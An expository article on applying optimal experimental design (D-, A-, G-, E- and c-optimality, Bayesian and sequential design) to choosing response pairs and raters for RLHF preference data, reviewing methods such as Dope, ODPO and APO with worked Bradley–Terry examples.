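# Choosing Raters and Response Pairs for Preference Data by Optimal Experimental Design

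## Preference data and what one comparison reveals

Preference data record people's choices between alternatives. In the training of large language models, the alternatives are usually two responses to the same prompt, and each record shows which one a person preferred. Developers use these records to make a model's responses more like the ones people choose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

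A computer can generate more responses cheaply, but every human choice costs money, so collecting preference data is a problem of experimental design. Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take when the budget allows only some of them. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) traces the subject back to 1918 and its modern form to 1959. For preference data, it can guide the choice of which responses to show and which people to ask. Below, a rater is a person who states a preference, a comparison is one question put to one rater, and a label is the rater's answer.

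### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people. Demonstrations are limited because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, qualities such as politeness or tone rarely have one correct response, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

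Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. Two of the models, Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4, were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater cared about the name, the fuller answer or the caveat.

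Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They usually build it by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, since otherwise training can favor responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

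Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current post-training into three parts: training on demonstrations, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers can be checked. In Lambert's account, preference data mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. A response's implicit score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, up to a term that cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. The choice of pairs matters here too. In the Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the information in a label has the same mathematical form for DPO as for a reward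 model, under a simplifying assumption about the language model.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1, and a 95% chance if they differ by 3. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so preference labels can determine only the differences between scores.

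In the original version of 1952, each item has a score of its own. That suits a fixed list of items, but a language model produces new responses all the time. Sun et al. (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore see the better foundation in a regression version from 1973, which computes scores from features. The features of a response are a list of numbers that a language model produces when it processes the prompt and response together. Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, then

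P(first preferred) = σ(θᵀz),

where z is the feature difference: the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. Fitting θ is then ordinary logistic regression, and a label on one pair also helps to score responses that no rater has seen.

Both assumptions are approximations. Training a reward model usually changes the features as well as the weights, and real preferences do not always fit a single score. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested the single-score assumption on 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the responses of two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any cycle of models would sum to zero, apart from chance variation. The share of the log odds that broke this rule was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the rule held (p = 0.008).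 The misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so a single score per model described these votes closely but not exactly. Xing adds that pooling votes across prompts and raters could produce the same pattern.

### The information in one comparison

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about a parameter by its Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. When the log-likelihood curves sharply around its peak, only a narrow range of parameter values fits the data well.

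For one comparison, let y be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and write p for σ(θᵀz). The log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)z. Substituting this into the derivative of ℓ and simplifying gives

∇ℓ = (y − p)z.

Differentiating once more gives

∇²ℓ = −p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

The label y has dropped out, so there is nothing left to average over. With the sign reversed, the information in one comparison is

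I(θ) = p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

Here zzᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th components of z. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the rater's answer. The information matrix is the sum of the information from independent labels. With many labels, its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights.

A single comparison provides information about the reward weights only along the direction z. In the South African example, the two responses differ in correctness, length and caution, so the label reflects the combined effect of those differences. Estimating each effect separately requires other pairs in which the three features vary independently. For a reward model with 4,096 features, the labels alone cannot determine every weight unless the labeled pairs include 4,096 linearly independent feature differences.

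One label also reveals far more about which response is better than about how much better it is. Xing measured this in data from a visual task in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set how much closer one bar was than the other. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. To learn how much better one response is, a developer needs many labels and a model that connects them.

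For a given z, the weight determines how much information a comparison gives. The weight is 0.25 when raters would split evenly, 0.09 at 90:10 and 0.0099 at 99:1, so one label at an even split gives about as much information as 25 labels at 99:1. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about the ability of either.

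### Why near-ties are not always the best questions

The information in a comparison depends on both the weight p(1 − p), which is largest for ties, and the feature difference z between the two responses. The Stanford slides give the rule "Measure where uncertainty is highest", meaning where p is near 0.5. This is correct for the test-taking model at the start of the slides, where questions differ only in difficulty and p(1 − p) is all of the information. Pairs of responses also differ in z. Two identical responses are a perfect tie, for example, but their feature difference is zero, so a label on them carries no information.

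With a single feature, the information is z²σ′(θz). A larger z raises z² but lowers σ′(θz). The table shows their product for θ = 1.

| Feature difference z | Chance p | Weight p(1 − p) | Information z²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.407 |
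| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.166 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition u·tanh(u/2) = 2, where u = |θz|. The solution is u ≈ 2.4, or p ≈ 0.92. The best question along this one direction is therefore one that raters would answer the same way about eleven times out of twelve. The peak is fairly flat, so any p between 0.88 and 0.95 keeps more than 90% of the maximum.

This result has long been known in medical statistics. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, consider trials that estimate how steeply the response to a drug rises with the dose. They set the doses on either side of a middle dose so that 8.3% of patients respond to the lower one and 91.7% to the higher one. Atkinson and Woods give a somewhat narrower range of probabilities, 0.15 to 0.85, as a general guide. Their examples also estimate an intercept, which a comparison does not need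 if the order of the two responses has no effect.

When responses vary on several features, two responses can differ greatly and still be evenly matched. Atkinson and Woods note that if two features have equal weights, the odds stay at 50:50 wherever the two cancel, however extreme their values. Suppose accuracy and courtesy each have a weight of 1. One response might lead by 3 units on accuracy and trail by 3 on courtesy. In another pair, the same two gaps might be only 0.1 each. Raters would split evenly on both pairs, but a label on the first carries 900 times as much information about how people trade accuracy against courtesy. Entropy sampling, a common rule that picks the pairs with predicted odds closest to even, ranks the two pairs equally. Shen and colleagues argue for considering both the predicted odds and the feature differences, so that the pairs cover a wide range of differences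 and few of the answers are easy to predict.

The value of p depends on θ, which the labels are supposed to estimate, so a designer has to start from a guess at θ or an estimate from an earlier batch of labels.

### Which pairs to show, and to whom

The design problem can now be stated. With a budget of T labels, which pairs should a developer show, and to which raters?

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, formalize the choice of response pairs. Two responses to a prompt allow one comparison, while ten allow 45. A thousand prompts with ten responses each offer 45,000 comparisons, and a budget of 5,000 labels covers a ninth of them. Han and colleagues propose generating the larger pool of responses and labeling only the most informative pairs. A design is the share of the budget that each possible comparison receives. Each design has its own information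 matrix, and choosing the best design requires a formal criterion for comparing these matrices.

The choice of pairs can affect more than precision. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model reproduces people's preferences exactly, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) 

(Correction: the paragraph below replaces the unfinished one above.)

Besides precision, the choice of pairs can affect which reward model fits best. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best fit depends on which responses developers sample for comparison when no Bradley–Terry model reproduces people's preferences exactly. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and most raters favor the better response in every pair. The difference between B and C is easy to see, so the log odds for that pair are five times as large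 as for either other pair. If the log odds are small, the fitted model ranks B above A when every pair gets the same number of labels, but ranks A first when three fifths of the labels compare A with B and each other pair gets one fifth.

Liu and colleagues describe a joint problem in which the designer selects both the comparison and the rater. The simplest version gives each rater a consistency β, which measures how reliably that person picks the response with the higher score. The chance of preferring the first response becomes σ(βθᵀz), and the information about θ becomes β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. In the task with the rotated bars, Xing found that the equivalent of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across the 25 participants. On a near-tie, one answer from the most consistent participant gave as much information as 36 answers from the least consistent.

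Unlike the bars, questions of tone or emphasis often have no correct answer that an experimenter can use to check who is reliable. Suppose a thousand raters each label the same pair once and split 500 to 500. The two responses may be equally good, or one may be better in a way that most raters missed. Or half the raters may want a short answer and half a detailed one, with every rater sure of their choice. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives the two responses equal scores in all three cases.

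The right allocation of the budget depends on why raters disagree. Moving labels to the more consistent raters makes sense if the disagreement is noise, but if raters hold different views, it can remove one side's view from the data. Liu and colleagues therefore ask what the labels should estimate: an average preference, the preference of a subgroup, each individual's preference, or some robust combination. The designer has to decide this before calculating any information matrix, because the choice determines what θ stands for.

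## The criteria of optimal design

Once a developer has decided what θ stands for, the next task is to rank the designs that fit the budget. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1959), in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems*, asked where an experimenter should take observations and in what proportions. For preference data, the places to observe are the comparisons in the design region, which is the set of comparisons that the candidate responses make possible. If a design ξ gives comparison i the weight wᵢ, meaning its share of the labels, the information per label is

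M(ξ, θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

T labels provide T times this matrix, and the covariance of the estimated parameters is approximately M⁻¹/T. Changing T only scales the covariance, so the best shares are the same for 1,000 labels as for 100,000. The shares must be rounded to give whole numbers of labels, but this loses little information if each question goes to many people. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, calculated that rounding the best design for a survey of 124 people would lose less than 0.01% of the information.

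### Five criteria

Two designs can cost the same, but one may estimate more precisely how much raters value accuracy, and the other how much they value courtesy. An optimality criterion ranks designs by reducing M to a single number.

| Criterion | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| D | maximize det M | Which design gives the smallest joint confidence region for all parameters? |
| A | minimize tr(M⁻¹) | Which design gives the smallest average variance of the parameters? |
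| G | minimize maxᵢ zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ | Which design makes the least certain prediction as precise as possible? |
| E | maximize λ_min(M) | Which design gives the most information in the direction where it has the least? |
| c | minimize cᵀM⁻¹c | Which design best estimates one chosen combination of parameters, cᵀθ? |

The parameter values that fit the labels well form roughly an ellipsoid, whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det M). D-optimality minimizes this volume. The trace in the A-criterion adds up the variances of the individual parameters, which are the diagonal entries of M⁻¹. In the E-criterion, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of M.

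c-optimality suits a developer with a single question, such as how much raters value courtesy. Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, treated the case of one parameter among several, where the aim is to minimize the variance of that parameter's estimate. Chernoff's results also cover experiments in which some observations cost more than others and the experimenter has a fixed sum of money.

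Changing the units of a feature can completely change the A-optimal and E-optimal designs. If a developer measures response length in hundreds of words instead of words, for example, the parameter for length becomes a hundred times larger and the variance of its estimate ten thousand times larger. The D-optimal design stays the same because the change multiplies every determinant by the same constant. This is useful for reward models, whose features come from a neural network and have no natural scale.

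### The equivalence theorem

The criteria usually lead to different designs, but Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* that D and G lead to the same designs in the linear model, where each observation is a weighted sum of features plus noise of constant variance. In that model, the design with the smallest joint confidence region also has the smallest worst-case prediction variance.

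In the linear model, M is simply Σᵢ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. The quantity zᵀM⁻¹z is the standardized prediction variance at z, meaning the variance of the prediction times T, in units of the noise variance. Under any design that can estimate all d parameters, its weighted average is d:

Σᵢ wᵢzᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ = tr(M⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ) = tr(M⁻¹M) = d.

The standardized variance zᵀM⁻¹z averages d over a design's observations, so its maximum is at least d. For a D-optimal design, the maximum is exactly d, because moving a small share of the observations to z changes log det M at the rate zᵀM⁻¹z − d. If this rate is positive for some z, moving observations there raises the determinant, so the design is not D-optimal. If the rate is not positive for any z, no small change raises the determinant, and since log det M is concave in the weights, no large change does either.

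For example, a straight line fitted to inputs between −1 and 1 has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. If half the observations are at each end, M is the identity matrix and the standardized variance at input x is 1 + x². This variance is largest at the two ends, where it equals 2, the number of parameters, so the design is both D-optimal and G-optimal.

Designers can use the theorem to test a design quickly by computing one number for each possible observation and checking that none exceeds d. There is always a D-optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 different points, the number of free entries in a symmetric d × d matrix. This limit is 3 for two parameters and about 8.4 million for a reward model with 4,096 features, so for such a model it rarely restricts anything in practice.

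Preference labels are not linear in θ, but a similar test works for them. As Röttger and colleagues explain, a Bradley–Terry design is D-optimal at a given θ exactly when p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate pair. Because p(1 − p) is small for lopsided pairs, a D-optimal design can leave their score differences with a large variance. It therefore need not be G-optimal if G refers to the variance of the score difference.

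### An example with three responses

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C, each with its own score. Only differences between scores matter, so C's score can stay at zero, which leaves two parameters. The feature differences are (1, −1) for the pair AB, (1, 0) for AC and (0, 1) for BC. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the information from these three pairs, each equal to the pair's weight times its p(1 − p). The rows of M are (q₁ + q₂, −q₁) and (−q₁, q₁ + q₃), so

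det M = (q₁ + q₂)(q₁ + q₃) − q₁² = q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃.

Each term corresponds to two comparisons that together connect all three responses. Röttger and colleagues use the general rule, which sums over the design's spanning trees, which are the smallest sets of comparisons that link every response to every other. If a response appears in no comparison, the design has no spanning tree and the determinant is zero.

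When the three responses are equally good, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair, so the determinant is largest when each pair gets one third of the labels.

Now suppose that A and B are equally good but C loses to each of them 95% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) is still 0.25 for AB but only 0.0475 for the other two. By symmetry AC and BC get the same weight v, which leaves 1 − 2v for AB:

det M = 2(0.25)(0.0475)v(1 − 2v) + (0.0475)²v².

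Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 0.25/(4 × 0.25 − 0.0475) ≈ 0.2625, so the D-optimal weights are about 0.475 for AB and 0.2625 each for AC and BC. AB gets the largest share because a label on AB carries more than five times as much information as a label on AC. More than half of the labels still involve C, because only those labels provide information about C's score.

Dividing the labels into equal thirds would have been nearly as good as the optimal design. D-efficiency compares a design with the optimal one by (det M / det M*)^(1/d), where M and M* are their information matrices. A design with an efficiency of one half needs twice as many labels as the optimal design for the same precision. Equal thirds have an efficiency of 0.963, so the optimal design needs about 4% fewer labels.

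The optimal design's advantage over equal weights grows with the spread in quality. Röttger and colleagues simulated choices among three options at a time, drawn from a set of six, with normally distributed scores. Equal weights had an average efficiency of 0.99 when the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.54 when the standard deviation was 2. In the latter case, the optimal design used only about 6 of the 20 possible questions. Equal weights can still be much better than no design. For 13 Indian Premier League cricket teams, the matches that took place had an efficiency of 0.78 for estimating playing strength, compared with 0.99 if every pair of teams had met equally often.

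The other criteria distribute the labels differently. The table gives each criterion's best weights when C loses 95% of the time, along with the variances of two score differences, multiplied by T. The A-criterion here averages the variances of the three score differences, the G-criterion takes the largest of the three variances, and the E-criterion uses scores that sum to zero.

| Design | Weight of AB | Weight of AC and of BC | T × variance of A − B | T × variance of A − C |
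|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0.333 | 11.0 | 34.3 |
| D-optimal | 0.475 | 0.262 | 8.0 | 42.1 |
| A-optimal | 0.243 | 0.379 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| G-optimal | 0.142 | 0.429 | 21.9 | 30.0 |
| E-optimal | 0.087 | 0.457 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| c-optimal for A − B | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | no estimate |

D-optimality favors the close pair, while A-, G- and E-optimality favor the lopsided ones. D-optimality uses a determinant, which is a product, so halving a small variance improves it as much as halving a large one. It therefore assigns labels where they reduce variance by the largest proportion. The other three criteria depend on the absolute size of the variances, and the largest variances involve C.

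Which set of comparisons is optimal thus depends on the criterion. The D-optimal design is a good choice for a developer who mainly wants to know whether A is better than B but also needs a rough score for C. Of the designs in the table that include C, however, it is the worst for measuring how far C falls behind.

### Designing before θ is known

All these weights depend on the unknown θ through p. The linear model does not have this problem because its information matrix does not contain θ. For the Bradley–Terry model, a designer needs some substitute for the true value of θ.

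One substitute is to guess θ and choose the design that is best at that value. Such a design is called locally optimal, the term in the title of Chernoff's paper. Mao and Kessels (2026), in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, describe the even simpler approach of setting every parameter to zero, as if people had no preferences. They call this assumption unrealistic, but for the three responses above it leads to equal thirds, which did well.

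A more specific guess is riskier. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) proves that when a D-optimal design uses the fewest possible pairs, those pairs form a chain. Suppose a designer expects A to beat B and B to beat C by equal margins. The chain A–B–C becomes optimal once each response beats the next about 74% of the time, with half the labels going to AB, half to BC and none to AC. But if A and C are actually equally good and B loses to both 95% of the time, the chain has an efficiency of only 0.43, so it needs more than twice as many labels as the best design. Splitting the labels equally among the three pairs would have an efficiency of 0.96.

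A designer who is unsure can average over a prior distribution π(θ) and choose the weights that maximize

∫ log det M(ξ, θ) π(θ) dθ.

Bayesian D-optimality uses a prior over several possible cases instead of a single guess. If the prior gives even odds to all three responses being equally good and to C losing 95% of the time, the best weights are 0.42 for AB and 0.29 each for AC and BC. The efficiency is at least 0.99 in both cases. Mao and Kessels prefer this approach to a single guess, particularly when there is plenty of prior information. Sports are a natural application because past results provide a lot of information about the players before a tournament begins. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen use Bayesian optimal design to decide who should play whom.

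Labels can also take over from the guess as they arrive. In sequential design, the designer collects some labels, estimates θ again and then chooses the next comparisons. The Stanford slides give a short formula for the D-optimal step. If Σ is the current covariance of the parameters, one more label on a pair raises the log determinant of the information by

log(1 + p(1 − p)zᵀΣz).

The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest p(1 − p)zᵀΣz. Labeling the same pair again is less useful. If this quantity starts at 1 for a pair and p stays the same, it falls to 1/2 after one label and to 1/3 after two, so other pairs soon become better choices.

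### Expected information gain

The same step-by-step approach works with a measure from information theory. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about θ that an answer would bring. If H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, then

expected information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)],

where E averages over the values of θ that are still plausible. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict now. The second is the part of this unpredictability that would remain even if θ were known.

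Entropy sampling ranks two pairs equally if both have predicted odds of 50:50, but their gains can differ. If every plausible θ implies even odds for a pair, the answer is pure chance and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the plausible values imply 90:10 and the other half 10:90, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the answer helps to decide between the two halves.

The calculation of expected information gain assumes that people answer. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, study surveys in which people choose a favorite from a list of products and may skip a question. A longer list can provide more information but takes more effort to answer. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply each question's expected information gain by the estimated chance of a response. They estimate that chance separately for each list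 length, from the questions that people have answered and skipped so far.

Fukuda and Inoue simulated seven products and 100 rounds of questions, with 120 possible questions in each round. Random selection ended with a squared error of 0.01304, and selection by information gain alone did worse, at 0.01519. Weighting the gain by the chance of a response reduced the error to 0.01192, and a faster search that examined only two thirds of the questions reduced it to 0.01171. These are improvements of about 9% and 10% over random selection, but they report no margin of error, so the exact size is uncertain. The poor result for unweighted gain still matters for preference data, where raters might skip or rush through the long, evenly matched responses that look most informative.

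### When the model is wrong

A long-standing objection to optimal design is that it concentrates observations on a few points, which can hide that the model is wrong. In the straight-line example, all observations are at the two ends, so the data cannot show whether the true relationship bends in between. Adding observations at the ends makes the estimated line more precise but does not help detect a bend.

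The chain A–B–C has the same weakness. It produces two proportions, one for AB and one for BC, and the model has two parameters, so it fits perfectly whatever raters think of A against C. Xing's test of the single-score assumption adds up the log odds around a cycle, so it cannot be applied to a chain, which has no cycle.

One remedy is to use some labels on comparisons that are not needed to fit the model, which can reduce efficiency only slightly. If each response beats the next 80% of the time, the chain of AB and BC is D-optimal. Moving a tenth of the labels to AC lowers the efficiency from 1 to 0.97 and lets the designer check whether the log odds for AC equal the sum of those for AB and BC. A small budget would detect only large violations, because A should beat C 94% of the time under the model, so a label on that pair carries little information.

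Model-robust design instead looks for weights that work reasonably well under several candidate models. Mao and Kessels illustrate the need for it with a survey about which health treatments the public would prioritize. The survey's researchers planned to estimate 15 main effects and 12 interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one attribute depends on another, as when the importance of a migraine's duration depends on its severity. The type of treatment interacted significantly only with the severity of the disease and the age of the patient, so the researchers dropped the other interactions, and their design was therefore optimal for a model they did not use. In Mao and Kessels's simulations, a model-robust design performed relatively well whichever model was true.

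A similar risk arises if a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of features. For example, raters may value detail only in correct answers. A design chosen to estimate the separate effects of detail and correctness might include too few pairs to show this.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, rely even less on a statistical model. They rank language models by scores calculated directly from the preference probabilities, such as a model's average chance of winning, so the scores remain meaningful when the Bradley–Terry model fails. Their A-optimal rule makes the chance of labeling a pair proportional to √(V/c), where V measures how much the uncertainty of the answer affects the scores and c is the cost of a label. If two pairs have the same V and one costs four times as much to label, it gets half the chance of selection.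 The rule also sets a minimum chance for every pair, because the estimator divides by the chance of selection and becomes unstable when that chance is close to zero.

In simulations with a budget of 2,000, this rule reduced the mean squared error by 4 to 15% compared with random selection, depending on the type of score, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Frauen and colleagues also compared an estimator based on the Bradley–Terry model with one that does not assume it. The first was the most accurate when the model held exactly, but the second did better when the simulated preferences departed from the model.

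## Choosing response pairs by a design criterion

The most direct way to apply these criteria is to keep the features of a pretrained language model fixed and learn only the weights θ. Every possible comparison then has a known feature difference z before anyone labels it, so a computer can search the whole design region for the most useful pairs.

Three methods from 2024 choose response pairs by a design criterion. Dope and ODPO choose all the pairs before collecting any labels, while APO chooses them in rounds.

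### Choosing every pair in advance

Dope, short for D-optimal preference elicitation, comes from Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. They start with a set of questions, each with K possible answers. A rater who receives a question ranks all its answers, so with K = 2 the task is an ordinary comparison. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the feature difference for every two answers to the same question.
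2. Find the shares of the budget, πᵢ for question i, that maximize log det V, where V = Σᵢ πᵢ Σ zzᵀ and the inner sum covers all pairs of answers to question i.
3. Draw questions at random with these probabilities and collect the rankings.
4. Fit θ by maximum likelihood and use it to rank the answers to every question, including questions that no rater saw.

For the second step, Mukherjee and colleagues extend Kiefer and Wolfowitz's equivalence theorem from single observations to lists. The D-optimal shares also minimize the largest prediction variance among the lists, where a list's variance is the sum of its pairs' variances. V does not contain the factor p(1 − p), so a designer can compute the shares once, without knowing θ.

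Choosing questions by the design criterion provably limits the squared error of the worst-predicted score difference. With two answers per question and n labels, this error is, with high probability, at most of order d²/n, where d is the number of features. Random selection has no such guarantee. If only one question in 10,000 provides information about some feature, random selection picks that question about once in 10,000 labels.

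Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with random selection, APO and two simpler designs. On artificial questions, Dope needed 60 rankings to match the best result its closest rivals reached with 100. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers, it needed 150 instead of 500, and on 2,000 from a dataset published by Anthropic, 300 instead of 1,000. All the labels were simulated. For the two public datasets, the researchers fitted a choice model to the existing labels and drew new ones from it. The savings therefore apply to raters who follow the model exactly.

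*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents ODPO, a method for ordinary pairs. ODPO finds the shares with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves some weight to the pair with the largest prediction variance zᵀV⁻¹z. By the equivalence theorem, the design is optimal once no pair has a variance above d. Raters then label the selected pairs, and the developer fits θ once.

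This search becomes slow when raters choose among several responses at once, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. A hundred responses shown three at a time give 161,700 sets. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) therefore run each Frank–Wolfe step on a random sample of the sets.

Scheid and colleagues judge a design by its simple regret. The response that the reward model scores highest for a prompt may have a lower true score than the best response, and simple regret is the largest such gap across prompts. They prove that ODPO's regret is at most of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of labels T is at least d². They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

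The rate implies that halving the regret takes about four times as many labels. The theorem is much less useful for deciding how many labels to buy, because the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000. The regret cannot exceed 2 under the paper's assumptions, but for a model with 768 features the upper bound stays above 2 until about 2.2 billion labels have been collected. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments showing how ODPO performs with a realistic budget.

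### Choosing pairs in rounds

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduces APO, which uses the labels collected so far to choose the next comparison. After every label, APO fits θ again and recomputes the information matrix H, including the factor p(1 − p). It then selects the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, which is the pair whose score difference is least certain. This is a step-by-step version of G-optimality.

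The guarantee again concerns the largest shortfall on any prompt, which Das and colleagues prove is at most of order d√(κ/T), where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that any pair could have. If the most lopsided pair has odds of 95:5, κ is 21. At 99:1, κ is 101, and the same guarantee requires almost five times as many labels.

They also construct a case in which random selection fails. There are 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and z is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are proportional to (1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by the same amount for every prompt. A developer who labels 500 prompts at random will probably miss the unusual one. The labels then provide information only about the first feature, and the fitted weights point along (1, 0). These weights give a negative score difference for the unusual prompt, so the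 reward model scores the wrong response higher. In the construction, this happens with at least 90% probability.

APO avoids this error because it selects the prompt with the most uncertain score difference, which is the unusual prompt until someone labels it. Random selection still performs very well on average, since it gets only one prompt in 10,000 wrong here. The example therefore supports active selection strongly if a single bad answer could do serious harm, but only weakly if the developer cares about typical answers.

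For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the method by selecting pairs in batches and replacing H with the sum of zzᵀ, which is faster to update. The selection then no longer depends on the labels, so a developer could compute the whole sequence of pairs in advance, as with Dope and ODPO. Because the matrix stays the same while a batch fills up, the batch can include several nearly identical pairs.

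In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive text in each pair as preferred. A reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs, chosen by APO, predicted preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. The second experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and Anthropic's dialogue data. With 2,000 labels each, the language model trained with APO's pairs beat the one trained with random pairs on 60% of test prompts.

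Both results probably overstate the advantage to expect with human raters. Positive sentiment is a simpler target than human preference. Das and colleagues deliberately filled more than half of the 8,000 training pairs in the dialogue test with near-ties, to show the importance of careful selection. Another reward model judged the winners in that test.

### Four premises

The argument for these methods has four premises:

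- A response's score is a weighted sum of known features.
- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The purpose of the labels is to estimate the weights accurately.
- There are many labels for each weight.

If all four are true, the covariance of the estimated weights is close to M⁻¹/T, and the design with the best information matrix gives the best reward model for the money.

A weighted sum of fixed features is fairly plausible because a large network has already turned the text into thousands of useful numbers. But the network computed those numbers to predict text, so they may not capture everything raters care about. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), whose method in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* chooses both raters and pairs, warn that a linear score can miss trade-offs that depend on context. For example, a joke may improve a reply about a film but spoil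 one about a funeral. More labels do not remove this error. A design may even increase it by favoring pairs with large feature differences, which are the most informative if the model is right but are often where a linear approximation is least accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested a mild departure from linearity by adding one term to one of five simulated features. Choosing pairs by their full information still gave an estimation error of 0.66, compared with 1.57 for random selection. This is some evidence that the method still works under small departures, but human preferences could differ from a linear score in many more ways.

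The Bradley–Terry assumption matters most when a design asks for repeated labels on the same pair. ODPO may assign many labels to one pair, and the theory treats them as independent answers with the same preference probability p. That is reasonable if all raters share the same θ. If raters hold opposing views, repeated labels measure only the share of raters who prefer each response.

### How many labels per weight

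The formula M⁻¹/T is an approximation for large T. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with five features, the shortfall in score began to follow the predicted 1/√T curve after about 700 labels, or 140 per weight. Their experiment on PRISM, the dataset of human feedback on many language models, used features from a larger Gemma model. The experiment had 3,072 weights and at most 5,000 labels, or 1.6 per weight. ODPO's condition that T be at least d² would require about 9.4 million labels.

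At the start, every direction is equally uncertain and the predicted odds are even for every pair, so the D-optimal step picks the pair with the largest feature difference. After each label, it favors pairs that differ in new directions. Covering all 3,072 directions once uses much of a budget of 5,000 labels. The resulting comparisons are varied and may well be useful, but the theorems about minimum variance do not yet apply with so few labels.

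Compressing the features gives a developer more labels per weight, which makes the premise about the number of labels easier to satisfy. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the 768 numbers describing each question and each answer to ten for Nectar and six for the Anthropic data. They then multiplied each of the question's numbers by each of the answer's, which gave 100 and 36 features. But compression also makes the premise about known features harder to satisfy. Mukherjee and colleagues used a random projection, which could discard distinctions that matter to raters.

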